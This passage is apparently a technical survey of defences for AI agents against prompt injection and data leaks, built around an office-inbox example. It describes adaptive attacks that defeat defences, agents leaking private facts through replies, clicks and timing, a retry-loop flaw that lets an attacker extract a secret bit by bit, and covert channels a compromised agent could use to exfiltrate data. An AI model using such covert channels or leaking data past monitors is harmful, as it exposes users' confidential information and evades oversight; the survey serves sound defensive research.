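Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, on the models and settings tested. Costa and colleagues used a single AgentDojo attack. SPA's tests used the same one, which *SPA* describes as a weak test of attacks that lie dormant in memory. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current leading models resist its standard attacks even without a defence. Yet Li and colleagues found that the most effective group of attacks in their AgentDojo tests succeeded every time against undefended GPT-5.6 Luna. PACE reduced the success rate to 8.1%. The two teams probably used different attacks or settings, and either result alone would be misleading about the model.

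An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such attackers succeeded in 100% of attempts against a combination of two defences that train models to resist planted text, and defeated 12 other defences almost as easily. Policy checks outside the model should hold up better, because clever wording doesn't change a label, but the direct evidence is limited. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases, with up to 50 attempts per case on one model. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%. All 30 attacks aimed at actions outside the user's request, so the search didn't test whether an attacker could add the sales figures to a reply that Alex had asked for.

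The results for FIDES depend heavily on the setup. On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, Kolluri and colleagues recorded no successful attacks against Prudentia and report that FIDES performs similarly. When Li and colleagues ran the same benchmark with newer models, attacks succeeded against FIDES in 24% to 40% of cases, more often than with no defence. Kravchenko and colleagues also recorded successful attacks on their own configurations of FIDES, but note that the policies they gave it didn't express some of the rules their tasks required. FIDES's guarantee covers only what its labels and policies express, so an auditor has to examine those in force during the run.

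## Tracing influence after a run

Cautious labels mark Priya's message as a possible influence on the agent's reply to Marco, but they mark everything else the agent had read by then the same way. An auditor wants to know whether the message did influence the reply, and usually has only the trace to work with.

### Influence, resemblance and order

A source influenced a message if the agent would have sent a different message, or none, had the source been replaced with neutral content. If Priya had written about the office car park instead, the agent could not have told Marco that the quarter ended about an eighth short. Her real message therefore influenced the reworded reply, even though the two share no phrase. If the agent would have confirmed Thursday's meeting either way, her message did not influence the confirmation.

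Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence. A reply telling Marco that the results come out next month resembles Priya's message, but the agent may have taken the date from the company calendar. Order in time is weaker still, because everything the agent wrote to Marco came after it read Priya's message.

In *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept neither as proof. Their program links two events in a trace only if the agent's software recorded one as the parent of the other, gave both the same call identifier, or recorded that it mapped a field from one into the other. This avoids false links, for example between two tool calls that happened to run side by side. But it would probably miss the link between Priya's message and the reworded reply, because ordinary software doesn't record what a model did with a text it read.

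A model may word the same reply differently each time, so "something else" has to mean a difference in what the message discloses. Influence is then a difference between two probabilities:

influence = Pr(disclosure | source as recorded) − Pr(disclosure | source neutralised)

Sources can also act together. Marco's question influenced the leak too, because without it the agent would not have written to him. Neutralising either message prevents the leak, so each looks fully responsible.

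The opposite happens when the same fact reaches the agent twice. If the inbox also held a spreadsheet with the sales figures, neutralising Priya's message alone would change nothing, and the test would wrongly clear it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing one copy has no effect when the output depends only on whether at least one copy remains. In its experiments on four small models, removing a passage and checking whether the output changed distinguished used passages from irrelevant ones with a score of 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Adding two more copies of the used passage lowered the score to between 0.54 and 0.69. An auditor therefore has to neutralise every copy of a fact at once.

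### How NeuroTaint works

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's log for flows from sources to sinks. The company lists which tools count as each. NeuroTaint then works as follows:

1. It builds a provenance graph, a map of where data came from. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, its session and the labels on its data. Each edge records that labelled data passed from one call to another, what kind of evidence shows this, and how strong the evidence is.
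2. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels beside the text. It also saves the graph when the session ends and reloads it when the next one begins, so a note that the agent loads days later still has its labels.
3. At each sink call, it finds every source with a path to that call and compares the source's text with the call's arguments.
4. If the comparison finds nothing, it puts the counterfactual question to a judge model.
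5. It reports each flow it finds as a path from source to sink.

The comparison in step 3 uses four methods, starting with the cheapest. NeuroTaint first looks for a canary that it added to the source's text when the agent read it. It then computes the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of symbols that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with gaps:

σ₂ = |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|)

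A score of 0.15 or more counts as a match. This threshold makes sense only if the program counts words or unbroken stretches of text, because almost any two English sentences share more than 15% of their characters in the same order.

The third method compares meaning. A small model gives each whole text an embedding **e**, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

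σ₃ = **e**(source) · **e**(argument) / (‖**e**(source)‖ × ‖**e**(argument)‖)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. NeuroTaint counts a score of 0.60 or more as a match, but requires at least 0.85 for text the agent loaded from memory or found in a document search.

A long web page can hide one relevant paragraph, because the rest of the page dilutes the similarity. The fourth method therefore splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and takes the best match:

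σ₄ = maxᵢ σ₃(chunkᵢ, argument)

The threshold for similarity is the same, and the match must also reach a minimum coverage of 0.10.

The judge model in step 4 receives two versions of the agent's history, identical except that the second has a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", in place of the source. The judge predicts whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments, and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. If it answers no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. When several sources lead to one call, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time, so the judge could miss the influence of a fact that appears in more than one source.

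Cai and colleagues describe NeuroTaint as an offline auditor, but two of its parts have to be in place during the run. A canary must be added to an email before the agent reads it, and labels must be attached to a note when the agent saves it. If a company's old traces include the full texts, it can still use the other comparisons and the judge when it installs NeuroTaint after a leak.

### The reworded and delayed leaks

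Suppose Priya wrote "Quarterly sales were $41.8 million, 12% below forecast" and the agent told Marco "The quarter ended about an eighth short of what the company had hoped". The reply contains no canary, and the two sentences have no word in common. Their embeddings should be fairly similar, but the similarity may not reach 0.60. If it doesn't, the judge has to predict whether the agent would have written the same reply without Priya's message. The agent could not have learned the size of the shortfall from anything else in the inbox, so a competent judge should answer no, and NeuroTaint then reports the flow.

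It would probably also report the real but harmless flow from Marco's question to the reply, since his question prompted the reply.

In the delayed leak, NeuroTaint stores Priya's label with the note about the quarter. A week later the agent loads the note, the label returns, and the figure in the reply matches her original text. If the agent had reworded the figure as well, the similarity would have had to reach 0.85, and such cases would depend on the judge more often.

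The judge could in principle also connect the moved meeting to Priya's message, because its question doesn't require any of her words to appear in the calendar entry.

Stored labels also need protection from tampering. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory entry, including its label, with the writer's key. It also links each new entry to the earlier entries that influenced it, and weights each link by the strength of that influence. A label for untrusted origin passes along a link only if the link's weight is above a threshold.

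These weights can fade as an agent summarises its own summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the weight of the link at step *K* was

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The fourth link had a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the label would survive four rewritings and disappear at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage to stop planted text in memory from triggering actions, and left leaks of private memories to other defences. An auditor who attached reader lists to the same links would lose them in the same way.

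### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that marked which source had reached which sink, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from the source should reach or influence the sink. The other half may contain both a source and a sink, but no flow between them. GPT-4.1 mini ran each scenario five times, and a scenario counted as flagged if NeuroTaint flagged at least three runs.

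NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, of which 187 had a real flow. Its precision, the share of flagged scenarios with a real flow, was 0.921. It missed 13 real flows, so its recall, the share of real flows that it flagged, was 0.935. Its F1, which combines the two measures, was 0.928. A baseline modelled on FIDES, which treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, scored 0.522.

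| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's recall | Baseline's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Similar meaning in one chunk | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Counterfactual question | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

Ten of the 13 misses were flows of meaning. In seven of these, the agent had reworded the text over several steps until too little similarity remained to detect. The judge missed the other three, where the source changed what the agent did but left little trace in the arguments. Detection was better for flows between sessions or between agents, with 28 of 30 caught, compared with 5 of 30 for the baseline.

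The 16 false alarms are more worrying for an office inbox. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the outgoing text covers the same topic as a source but doesn't come from it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. This is partly because NeuroTaint reports a flow once a text comparison finds a match, without using the judge to check whether the agent would have sent the same thing anyway.

Precision looks high partly because only 14 of the 200 scenarios without a flow are such cases. If 100 had been, and NeuroTaint had flagged them at the same rate, precision would have been about 0.65. Colleagues who write to one another about the same quarter constantly produce this kind of overlap.

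### Weaknesses of the test

Cai and colleagues wrote both the detector and the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories of real flow follow the detector's stages. Two of them reviewed all the scenarios and settled the correct answers before comparing the systems, which prevents some bias. But the answers record what the designers intended to happen in each scenario, and nobody confirmed them by rerunning the agent without the source.

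NeuroTaint's usual threshold for similar meaning was 0.60, but "safe-control policies" used 0.95. If the higher threshold applied to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint was stricter in the cases where any detection would be a false alarm, and the reported number of false alarms is too low.

The baseline is also a poor stand-in for FIDES, which was designed to block actions, not to determine which source caused them. FIDES labels data cautiously, so within a session it should over-report and rarely miss anything, but the baseline missed 67 of the 170 flows that didn't cross sessions or agents. In four frameworks the baseline flagged nothing, which suggests a problem with the setup. NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on two older benchmarks of unsafe actions, which don't mark flows.

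NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents and to 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because these models stopped some attacks before any information reached a sink. TaintBench still counts these scenarios as flows, so a detector that correctly reports nothing is marked as having missed one. The published figures don't separate stopped attacks from flows that NeuroTaint overlooked, so its true recall on stronger models is unknown.

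The audit itself is cheap. It took 0.25 seconds per run on average, and a question to the judge used 457 tokens.

### Rerunning the agent

NeuroTaint's judge predicts the result of a rerun instead of performing one. There is some evidence that models are bad at related predictions. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models name the mistake in failed attempts to repair software, then restarted the agent from different points in each attempt. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that the models named. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step.

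Predicting whether one email led to one reply is easier than finding one bad step in a long programming session, and NeuroTaint's judge did well on its 40 scenarios. Still, when a verdict matters, an auditor should test the prediction.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for doing so. It restores the conversation at a chosen step, changes one thing and reruns the agent from there many times. It can substitute a different action, tool result or model, edit the history, or have the agent decide again. For the reworded leak, an auditor would replace the text of Priya's message and count how many of the new replies disclose the result. If 18 of 20 reruns with her message disclosed it and none of 20 without it did, the estimated influence would be 0.9.

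The reruns with the original message are necessary because an agent's behaviour varies by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call such a control a placebo. They tested how well models could repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action *a* at step *t* to *a′*. The score was the difference in success over *k* = 5 continuations of each kind:

ρ = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a)

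Y is 1 if the continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Without the second term, a model's score would include recoveries the agent would have made anyway. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points.

Shah's tool can also divide responsibility between joint causes, such as Priya's message and Marco's question. It uses the Shapley value, which averages how much each cause adds across every possible order of introducing the causes. In an artificial test where a failure required two faulty steps, the tool assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases like this, where the right answer is known.

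A rerun is good evidence only if it starts from the state the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this by restoring 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

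The snapshots had omitted the environment's position in its random number sequence, and restoring that as well removed every difference. The final task scores were identical throughout, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program instead of a model, and didn't measure how much such differences affect a real agent. They recommend that anyone who bases a finding on reruns also report how often an unedited rerun matched the original.

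Alex's case would raise further difficulties:

- His mailbox has changed since the run. The auditor has to supply the recorded tool results, and block real sending so that the rerun doesn't give Marco the figures again.
- A hosted model can respond differently to the same input even at its most predictable setting, and its provider may have withdrawn the version that Alex's agent used. Shah's tool reports how often a replay matches the original actions and doesn't assume that it will.
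- Editing the conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the delayed leak, the note would still contain the figure if the auditor removed Priya's message but restarted the agent in the second session. The rerun has to begin before the agent read her message.

Some defences perform a counterfactual test during the run. AttriGuard, by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, runs the model a second time before each tool call, with the same past actions but with outside text rewritten to sound less like an instruction. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the second run doesn't produce an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the first. He and colleagues define the quantity they want to estimate as

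CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes call *c*, and p⁰(c) is the probability once outside text can inform the agent but no longer steer it. AttriGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set and used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent. When an automated search adapted its attacks to the defence, 6.6% succeeded against Gemini 2.5.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test from a restored snapshot, without letting the test runs affect anything outside them. In its evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and false alarms occurred in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases.

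Neither method would reliably catch an accidental leak to Marco. Both remove instructions from outside text and keep the facts, so the second run would still have Priya's figures and would probably produce the same reply. An auditor has to remove her data from the second run to find out whether it influenced the message.

### Reading influence from a model's attention

Xu and colleagues offer an alternative that takes less computation than rerunning the agent. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves from one token to another only through attention. They gave a computer-checked proof that very small changes to a passage don't affect the output if no later token attends to it. Attention to a passage doesn't prove that it influenced the output, because a model can attend to a passage without using it. Faint attention doesn't rule out influence either, since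 a larger change to the passage could still alter the output.

Their tool, Sightline, therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention go with use. It reads the recorded input and output in a single pass through the model and gives every part of the input a score. To choose the cut-off, it takes one real flow from each of *n* groups of examples, sorts the scores and uses the *k*-th lowest, where

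k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and α is the share of real flows that the user is willing to miss. With 999 groups and an α of 1%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. The miss rate then stays at or below 1% on average, as long as new cases resemble the examples.

With that setting, Sightline dropped 44% to 66% of the inputs that had not reached the output, compared with 22% to 38% for the best competing method for each model, in tests based on code from 2,103 families of software projects. In a test on agents under attack, with the target set at 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real flows.

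Sightline also works on duplicated facts, where removal fails, scoring at least 0.99 on them. It does better than the GIF score when a model is confident, because GIF then tends towards zero even if the passage determined the answer. An auditor can use Sightline on a commercial model's recorded calls by running them through an open model, which changed accuracy by at most 4.2 points in either direction.

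These scores measure agreement with three language models' labels of which inputs were used, so they don't show what reruns would have found. A 1% average miss rate also doesn't rule out a miss on a particular message. If Sightline finds no flow from Priya's message to the reply, the auditor has a reason to look elsewhere first, but no proof that the message had no influence.

### Whether the flow was permitted

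A real flow from Priya's message to an email isn't a violation if the email went to the finance team. NeuroTaint's graph would look much the same for that email as for the one to Marco, because its labels record where data came from but not who may read it.

Cai and colleagues tested a second stage in which another model reviews each flagged flow. They told the reviewer to assume that information did flow and decide only whether a security filter should block the action. The table shows the results for all 400 scenarios.

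| System | Real flows flagged or blocked, of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint alone | 187 | 16 |
| With GPT-4.1 mini as reviewer | 126 | 0 |
| With GPT-4.1 as reviewer | 169 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewer | 172 | 1 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 as reviewer | 179 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 removed every false alarm but also discarded eight real flows. This is a good result for filtering mistakes, but it provides little evidence that the reviewer can tell allowed flows from unauthorised ones, because the scoring treats every real flow as one to block, so the test contains no flow that was both real and allowed. The reviewer's instructions also mention harmless topic overlap, the main cause of NeuroTaint's false alarms, and its input includes the scenario's identifier and flow type, which may have been clues to the answer.

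In Alex's case, the reviewer would have Priya's message and the reply to Marco, but no list of permitted readers. It could infer that unpublished sales figures are probably sensitive, but it couldn't determine that Marco lacks access and a colleague in finance has it unless the company supplied that information.

Ying and colleagues use a policy fixed before the run to decide what is authorised. Ordinary code applies the policy to the recorded events, so anyone with the same trace and policy can recompute the verdict without a model. Every claim must cite the events that support it, and the program reports "unknown" when needed evidence is missing. In 85.8% of 120 cases from five agent frameworks, the program got the whole diagnosis right, including the action, its arguments, the policy verdict and the evidence. The recorded events did not support 3.6% of its claims.

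An auditor could combine the approaches by using NeuroTaint or a rerun to connect the reworded reply to Priya's message, then checking the list of readers in force that day to decide whether Marco was allowed to receive it. Another auditor could reproduce the decision about permission, but the link between the two texts would still rest on a similarity score, a model's prediction or a set of reruns.

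## Leaks through choices, timing and small answers

When Alex's agent moves the hiring meeting, Marco infers from the new date that sales missed the forecast. This is an implicit flow, in which protected data affect the agent's actions and an observer infers the data from those actions. In an explicit flow, such as the copied or reworded leak, the data themselves reach the recipient.

Agents can disclose a lot through their choices. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay. The prompts mixed facts the task needed with private facts it didn't need, such as a divorce. Across 1,080 runs with three OpenAI models, the agents revealed unneeded facts about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through typed text.

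Some of those clicks revealed the private fact explicitly, such as choosing a filter labelled "Recently Divorced". Others only hinted at it, which text matching can't detect, so Roh and colleagues used a model as judge. They told the judge which facts were private and what the agent planned to do next. A website doesn't have this information, so the count may include hints that no real observer would notice.

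An agent can disclose facts even by declining to act. Shim and colleagues cut this kind of leakage from 34.7% to zero on a live agent by using a check outside the model.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a strict standard for such leaks in 1982. A system has noninterference if what an outsider sees is the same whatever the secret is. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that look identical to the outsider, written d₁ ≈ d₂. Then noninterference requires

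d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

where run(d) is the state of the data after the agent has finished. To test Alex's agent, one would compare two inboxes that differ only in Priya's figures.

Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy. It takes the steps the agent performed in one run and treats them as a fixed function *g* that changes the data. The requirement is that the same steps have the same visible effect on both versions:

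d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The table shows how both properties apply to the moved meeting. The fixed step is moving the meeting to the week after publication, as the agent did when sales were bad.

| | Sales 12% below forecast | Sales 12% above forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Moves the meeting | Leaves it on Thursday |
| Marco's calendar after the agent's own run | New date | Thursday |
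| Marco's calendar after the fixed step | New date | New date |

When the agent chooses its own steps, Marco's calendar depends on the figures, so the agent violates noninterference. Explicit secrecy holds because the fixed step puts the same date in the calendar for both inboxes. Explicit secrecy would fail if the agent had forwarded Priya's message to Marco, because the same forwarding step would send him different figures from each inbox.

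The formula can miss the copied leak because it treats the arguments of each tool call as part of the fixed steps. If the model itself types "$41.8 million" into a reply, those steps send the same text from both inboxes, so the reply satisfies the formula. FIDES can still block that reply because of its label, so the label check is stricter here than the property behind it.

Costa and colleagues also assume that the model always gives the same response to the same input. Their guarantee does not cover the order and timing of tool calls or the size of network packets.

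### The case for a weaker guarantee

Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean stopping an agent from taking any visible action after it reads anything confidential. Once Alex's agent had opened Priya's message, it couldn't confirm a meeting, decline one or answer anyone who wasn't allowed to see the figures. They consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise, and note that TaintDroid and web browsers use it too.

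Sometimes the visible action has to depend on the secret. A login page must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, and the company's own rule makes hiring depend on sales. In Alex's case, the date of the hiring meeting would reveal nothing if the meeting were held after publication every quarter, whatever the results. But somebody has to notice the problem and choose that rule before the agent reads the figures.

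Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that a system that ignores some flows by design is hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended release from a real leak. They add that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, since leaks through control can then be efficient. This applies to agents because the text an agent reads largely determines what it does next.

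### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Its programs can query a model, run code the model writes, and copy or clear a conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the program's current position. The position's label combines the labels of all the data that determined which step the program would take next. As in SPA, a date that depends on Priya's figures therefore inherits their restrictions.

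Steps that a program skips are harder to track. Suppose a program makes a public note that the meeting stays on Thursday, then changes the note only if sales missed the forecast. A system that labels data when the program changes it will mark the changed note as confidential. Otherwise, the note stays unchanged and public, and its wording reveals that sales met the forecast.

Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as it runs the program. LLMbda avoids the flaw by stopping any program that tries to alter a public conversation after a confidential decision.

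A stopped program can itself reveal something, because it may stop only when sales are bad. The guarantee permits this, which makes it "termination-insensitive". It also has to allow for a model whose responses vary by chance, so it compares probabilities. Let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result under two versions of the secret. They may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes. The two are compatible if some ω satisfies

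μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σω ≤ 1

for every possible result. The theorem is that any LLMbda program gives compatible probabilities whenever the two versions differ only in data the observer may not see.

Suppose that when sales are good, the agent keeps the meeting on Thursday in 90% of runs and fails to finish in the other 10%. When sales are bad, it keeps the meeting on Thursday in 60% of runs, and a policy check stops the other 40%. The two cases are compatible because an ω that gives Thursday 90% covers both. Now suppose that when sales are bad, the agent instead moves the meeting to a new date in 60% of runs. Then ω would have to give Thursday 90% and the new date 60%, which add up to more than 100%. The theorem rules out such a program if the date is public.

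The theorem also limits how much stopping can reveal. The statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most the average chance of not finishing. In the permitted example, that limit is 25% and the actual distance is 15%.

Repetition can defeat this limit. CaMeL's interpreter ran inside an ordinary retry loop that didn't track labels, so an attacker could learn one bit from each attempt and eventually extract a whole secret. Garby and colleagues put their agent's retry loop inside the language, where the theorem covers it. Repeatedly restarting a stopped agent by hand could recreate the problem.

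They checked the proof by computer, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. It doesn't require the model to behave well, so it holds even if the model writes malicious code. It does depend on other conditions:

- Developers have to label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- All data sources have to be part of the program. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real mailboxes and calendars are outside it.
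- The model's response may depend only on the conversation it receives, not on a hidden memory.
- The observer sees the program's results, not how long it took or what network traffic it produced.

A program may also relabel untrusted data as trusted. The proof shows that relabelling can't expose confidential data, but relabelling does weaken the protection against planted instructions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, and both successful attacks relied on relabelling. When not under attack, the agent completed 75% of tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. These tests measured resistance to planted instructions, so they provide no direct evidence about leaks like the moved meeting.

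### Measuring small answers in bits

If some leakage is unavoidable, it helps to measure it. An answer with *n* possible values releases at most

log₂ n bits

on average. A yes-or-no answer therefore releases at most one bit, and a choice among eight at most three. Whether the meeting moves is worth at most one bit to Marco. If the agent picks one of eight dates and its choice depends on the figures, the date can tell him up to three.

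An answer releases less information if Marco could have predicted it. If he was already 90% sure that sales had missed the forecast, finding out gives him about 0.47 bits on average. But bits measure the amount of information, not its importance, and a single bit could be all Marco wants to know before he sells his shares.

A series of small answers can also reveal an exact figure. Suppose Marco knows that sales were between zero and $102.3 million, reported to the nearest $0.1 million. That leaves 1,024 possible values. He asks whether sales were at least $51.2 million, and the agent says no, which leaves 512. He asks whether they were at least $25.6 million, and the agent says yes, which leaves 256. If each question halves the remaining values, ten answers identify the figure, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

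A policy that accepts typed answers could approve all ten, because each is a yes or no with the same label as before, and the label doesn't record the earlier answers. Costa and colleagues say one could extend their system to check the whole history of a run. Such a check could refuse the fourth question about the same figures, but it would need to keep a running total.

### What a cumulative budget needs

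A budget limits the total that may leak about one secret. For Priya's figures, it would have to meet several conditions:

- The total has to follow the figures across messages, files and sessions. Otherwise Marco could ask five questions today and five next week, or ask about a spreadsheet that repeats her message.
- People who might compare notes need a shared total, since five answers to Marco and five to a friend reveal as much as ten to Marco.
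- Refusals and actions count too. If the agent refuses only when the true answer is yes, the refusal is an answer.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a working budget for a related problem. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document, while a stronger model in the cloud sees only what the user approves, such as the question. The two models write the answer together, which could reveal the document's contents to the cloud provider.

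In one common arrangement, the small model sends drafts to the cloud for checking. Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in test documents and asked for it 48 times. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five sessions the cloud received all six digits in drafts that it then rejected. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed these leaks.

Their system, ADLER, sends the cloud nothing except the answer so far. A ledger on the user's computer then charges for each token of the answer. The charge depends on how far the private document shifts the probabilities for that token away from what public information alone would give. If μₜ and pₜ are the two sets of probabilities for token *t*, and D is a standard measure of the distance between them, the ledger ensures that

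Σₜ D(μₜ ‖ pₜ) ≤ β

where β is the budget. When it runs out, the private document stops influencing the answer. The idea resembles a counterfactual test, but ADLER makes the comparison while it writes instead of afterwards.

ADLER measures β in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing the code could still be as high as 34%, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. This is because the guarantee limits the average across runs, so some runs can reveal a lot. Keeping the chance below 0.1% would take a budget of about 0.006 nats.

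Budgets that small limit how useful an answer can be. On arithmetic problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, ADLER with its smallest local model got 83% right without a limit, using an average of 72 nats per answer. With a 16-nat budget it got 2.4% right, no better than the cloud model working without the numbers. When the cloud model instead wrote a program for the user's computer to run offline, 69% of the answers were right and none of the numbers were disclosed. Questions about documents needed fewer nats, with a median of 10 per answer.

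The budgets add up, so ten answers at 4 nats each could release 40 nats in total. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document. The method covers only the words of an answer, so using it for Alex's inbox would require extending it to actions such as moving a meeting. It also needs the model's token probabilities and other features that commercial providers offer only in part.

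### Timing and network traffic

Encryption hides the content of an agent's traffic but not its timing or volume, so an observer on the network can learn from the agent's activity without reading its messages. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that timing and volume alone are enough to tell different agent behaviours apart. Using several agents doesn't hide the task either. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), an observer who saw the traffic of only one participating agent could still detect joint tasks.

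Research agents are especially exposed because they visit 70 to 140 sites in a short time to answer one question. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct the user's question from the sites visited and the timing of the visits. By their own measure of similarity, the model recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the questions. They also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions.

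The observer could be an internet provider or the operator of an office network. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user did not hide the sites with a VPN or similar service. Visiting a narrower range of sites or adding decoy traffic made the attack 29% less effective on average.

If Alex's agent reads Priya's message and then looks up how companies announce disappointing results, the sites it visits could reveal the bad quarter to anyone watching the network. Label checks on outgoing text wouldn't catch this. ADLER's guarantee doesn't cover timing either, because the work done on the user's computer can take longer for some documents than for others.

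### Covert channels and what remains

The leaks described so far are side effects of the agent's work. A compromised agent could also leak information on purpose, by arranging harmless-looking actions according to a code that an accomplice knows. Butler Lampson described such covert channels in 1973 as "not intended for information transfer at all". His example was the load that one program puts on a shared computer, which another program can observe.

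Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, proposes to measure and limit these channels in an agent's outgoing messages. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, but not the computer that runs the checks. The aim is to reduce the channels' capacity until it is too small to be useful. Some leakage will remain, because the agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

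To measure that capacity, one hides random bits in test messages, applies the defence and has a receiver try to recover them. If X is the bit sent and Y the bit recovered, the capacity is their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information is one bit if the receiver recovers every random bit, and zero if the result is unrelated to what the agent sent. Metere prefers it to the receiver's accuracy because a closed channel rarely gives exactly 50% accuracy in a small sample, so it can appear to leak slightly. Mutual information has a similar bias, which a statistical correction reduces.

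With every check enforced, the measured capacity was zero for all the text methods tested. The default settings, which only record some kinds of suspicious text to avoid damaging legitimate messages, reduced capacity by 60.2% on average. One image channel couldn't be closed without ruining the pictures, so the defence limits it to three bits per image by default.

Timing required a stronger measure. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed rate closed it. The fixed rate delays messages, which matters for an agent that should answer promptly.

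These zeros apply to 14 of the 15 methods that Metere tested across text, images and audio, and an attacker may use an untested one. The text checks also cover only the text of messages, so they wouldn't detect the moved meeting unless someone added a similar check to the calendar.

The proposal includes a capacity ledger for each destination. Suspicious content uses up an allowance, and the system delays or blocks further messages once the allowance runs out. Because the allowance refills over time, it limits the rate of leakage but not the total. That helps protect a password the company changes every day, but it helps less with sales figures that must stay secret for a month. If a compromised agent could convey one bit a day by answering or staying silent, it could identify one of 1,024 possible figures in ten days.
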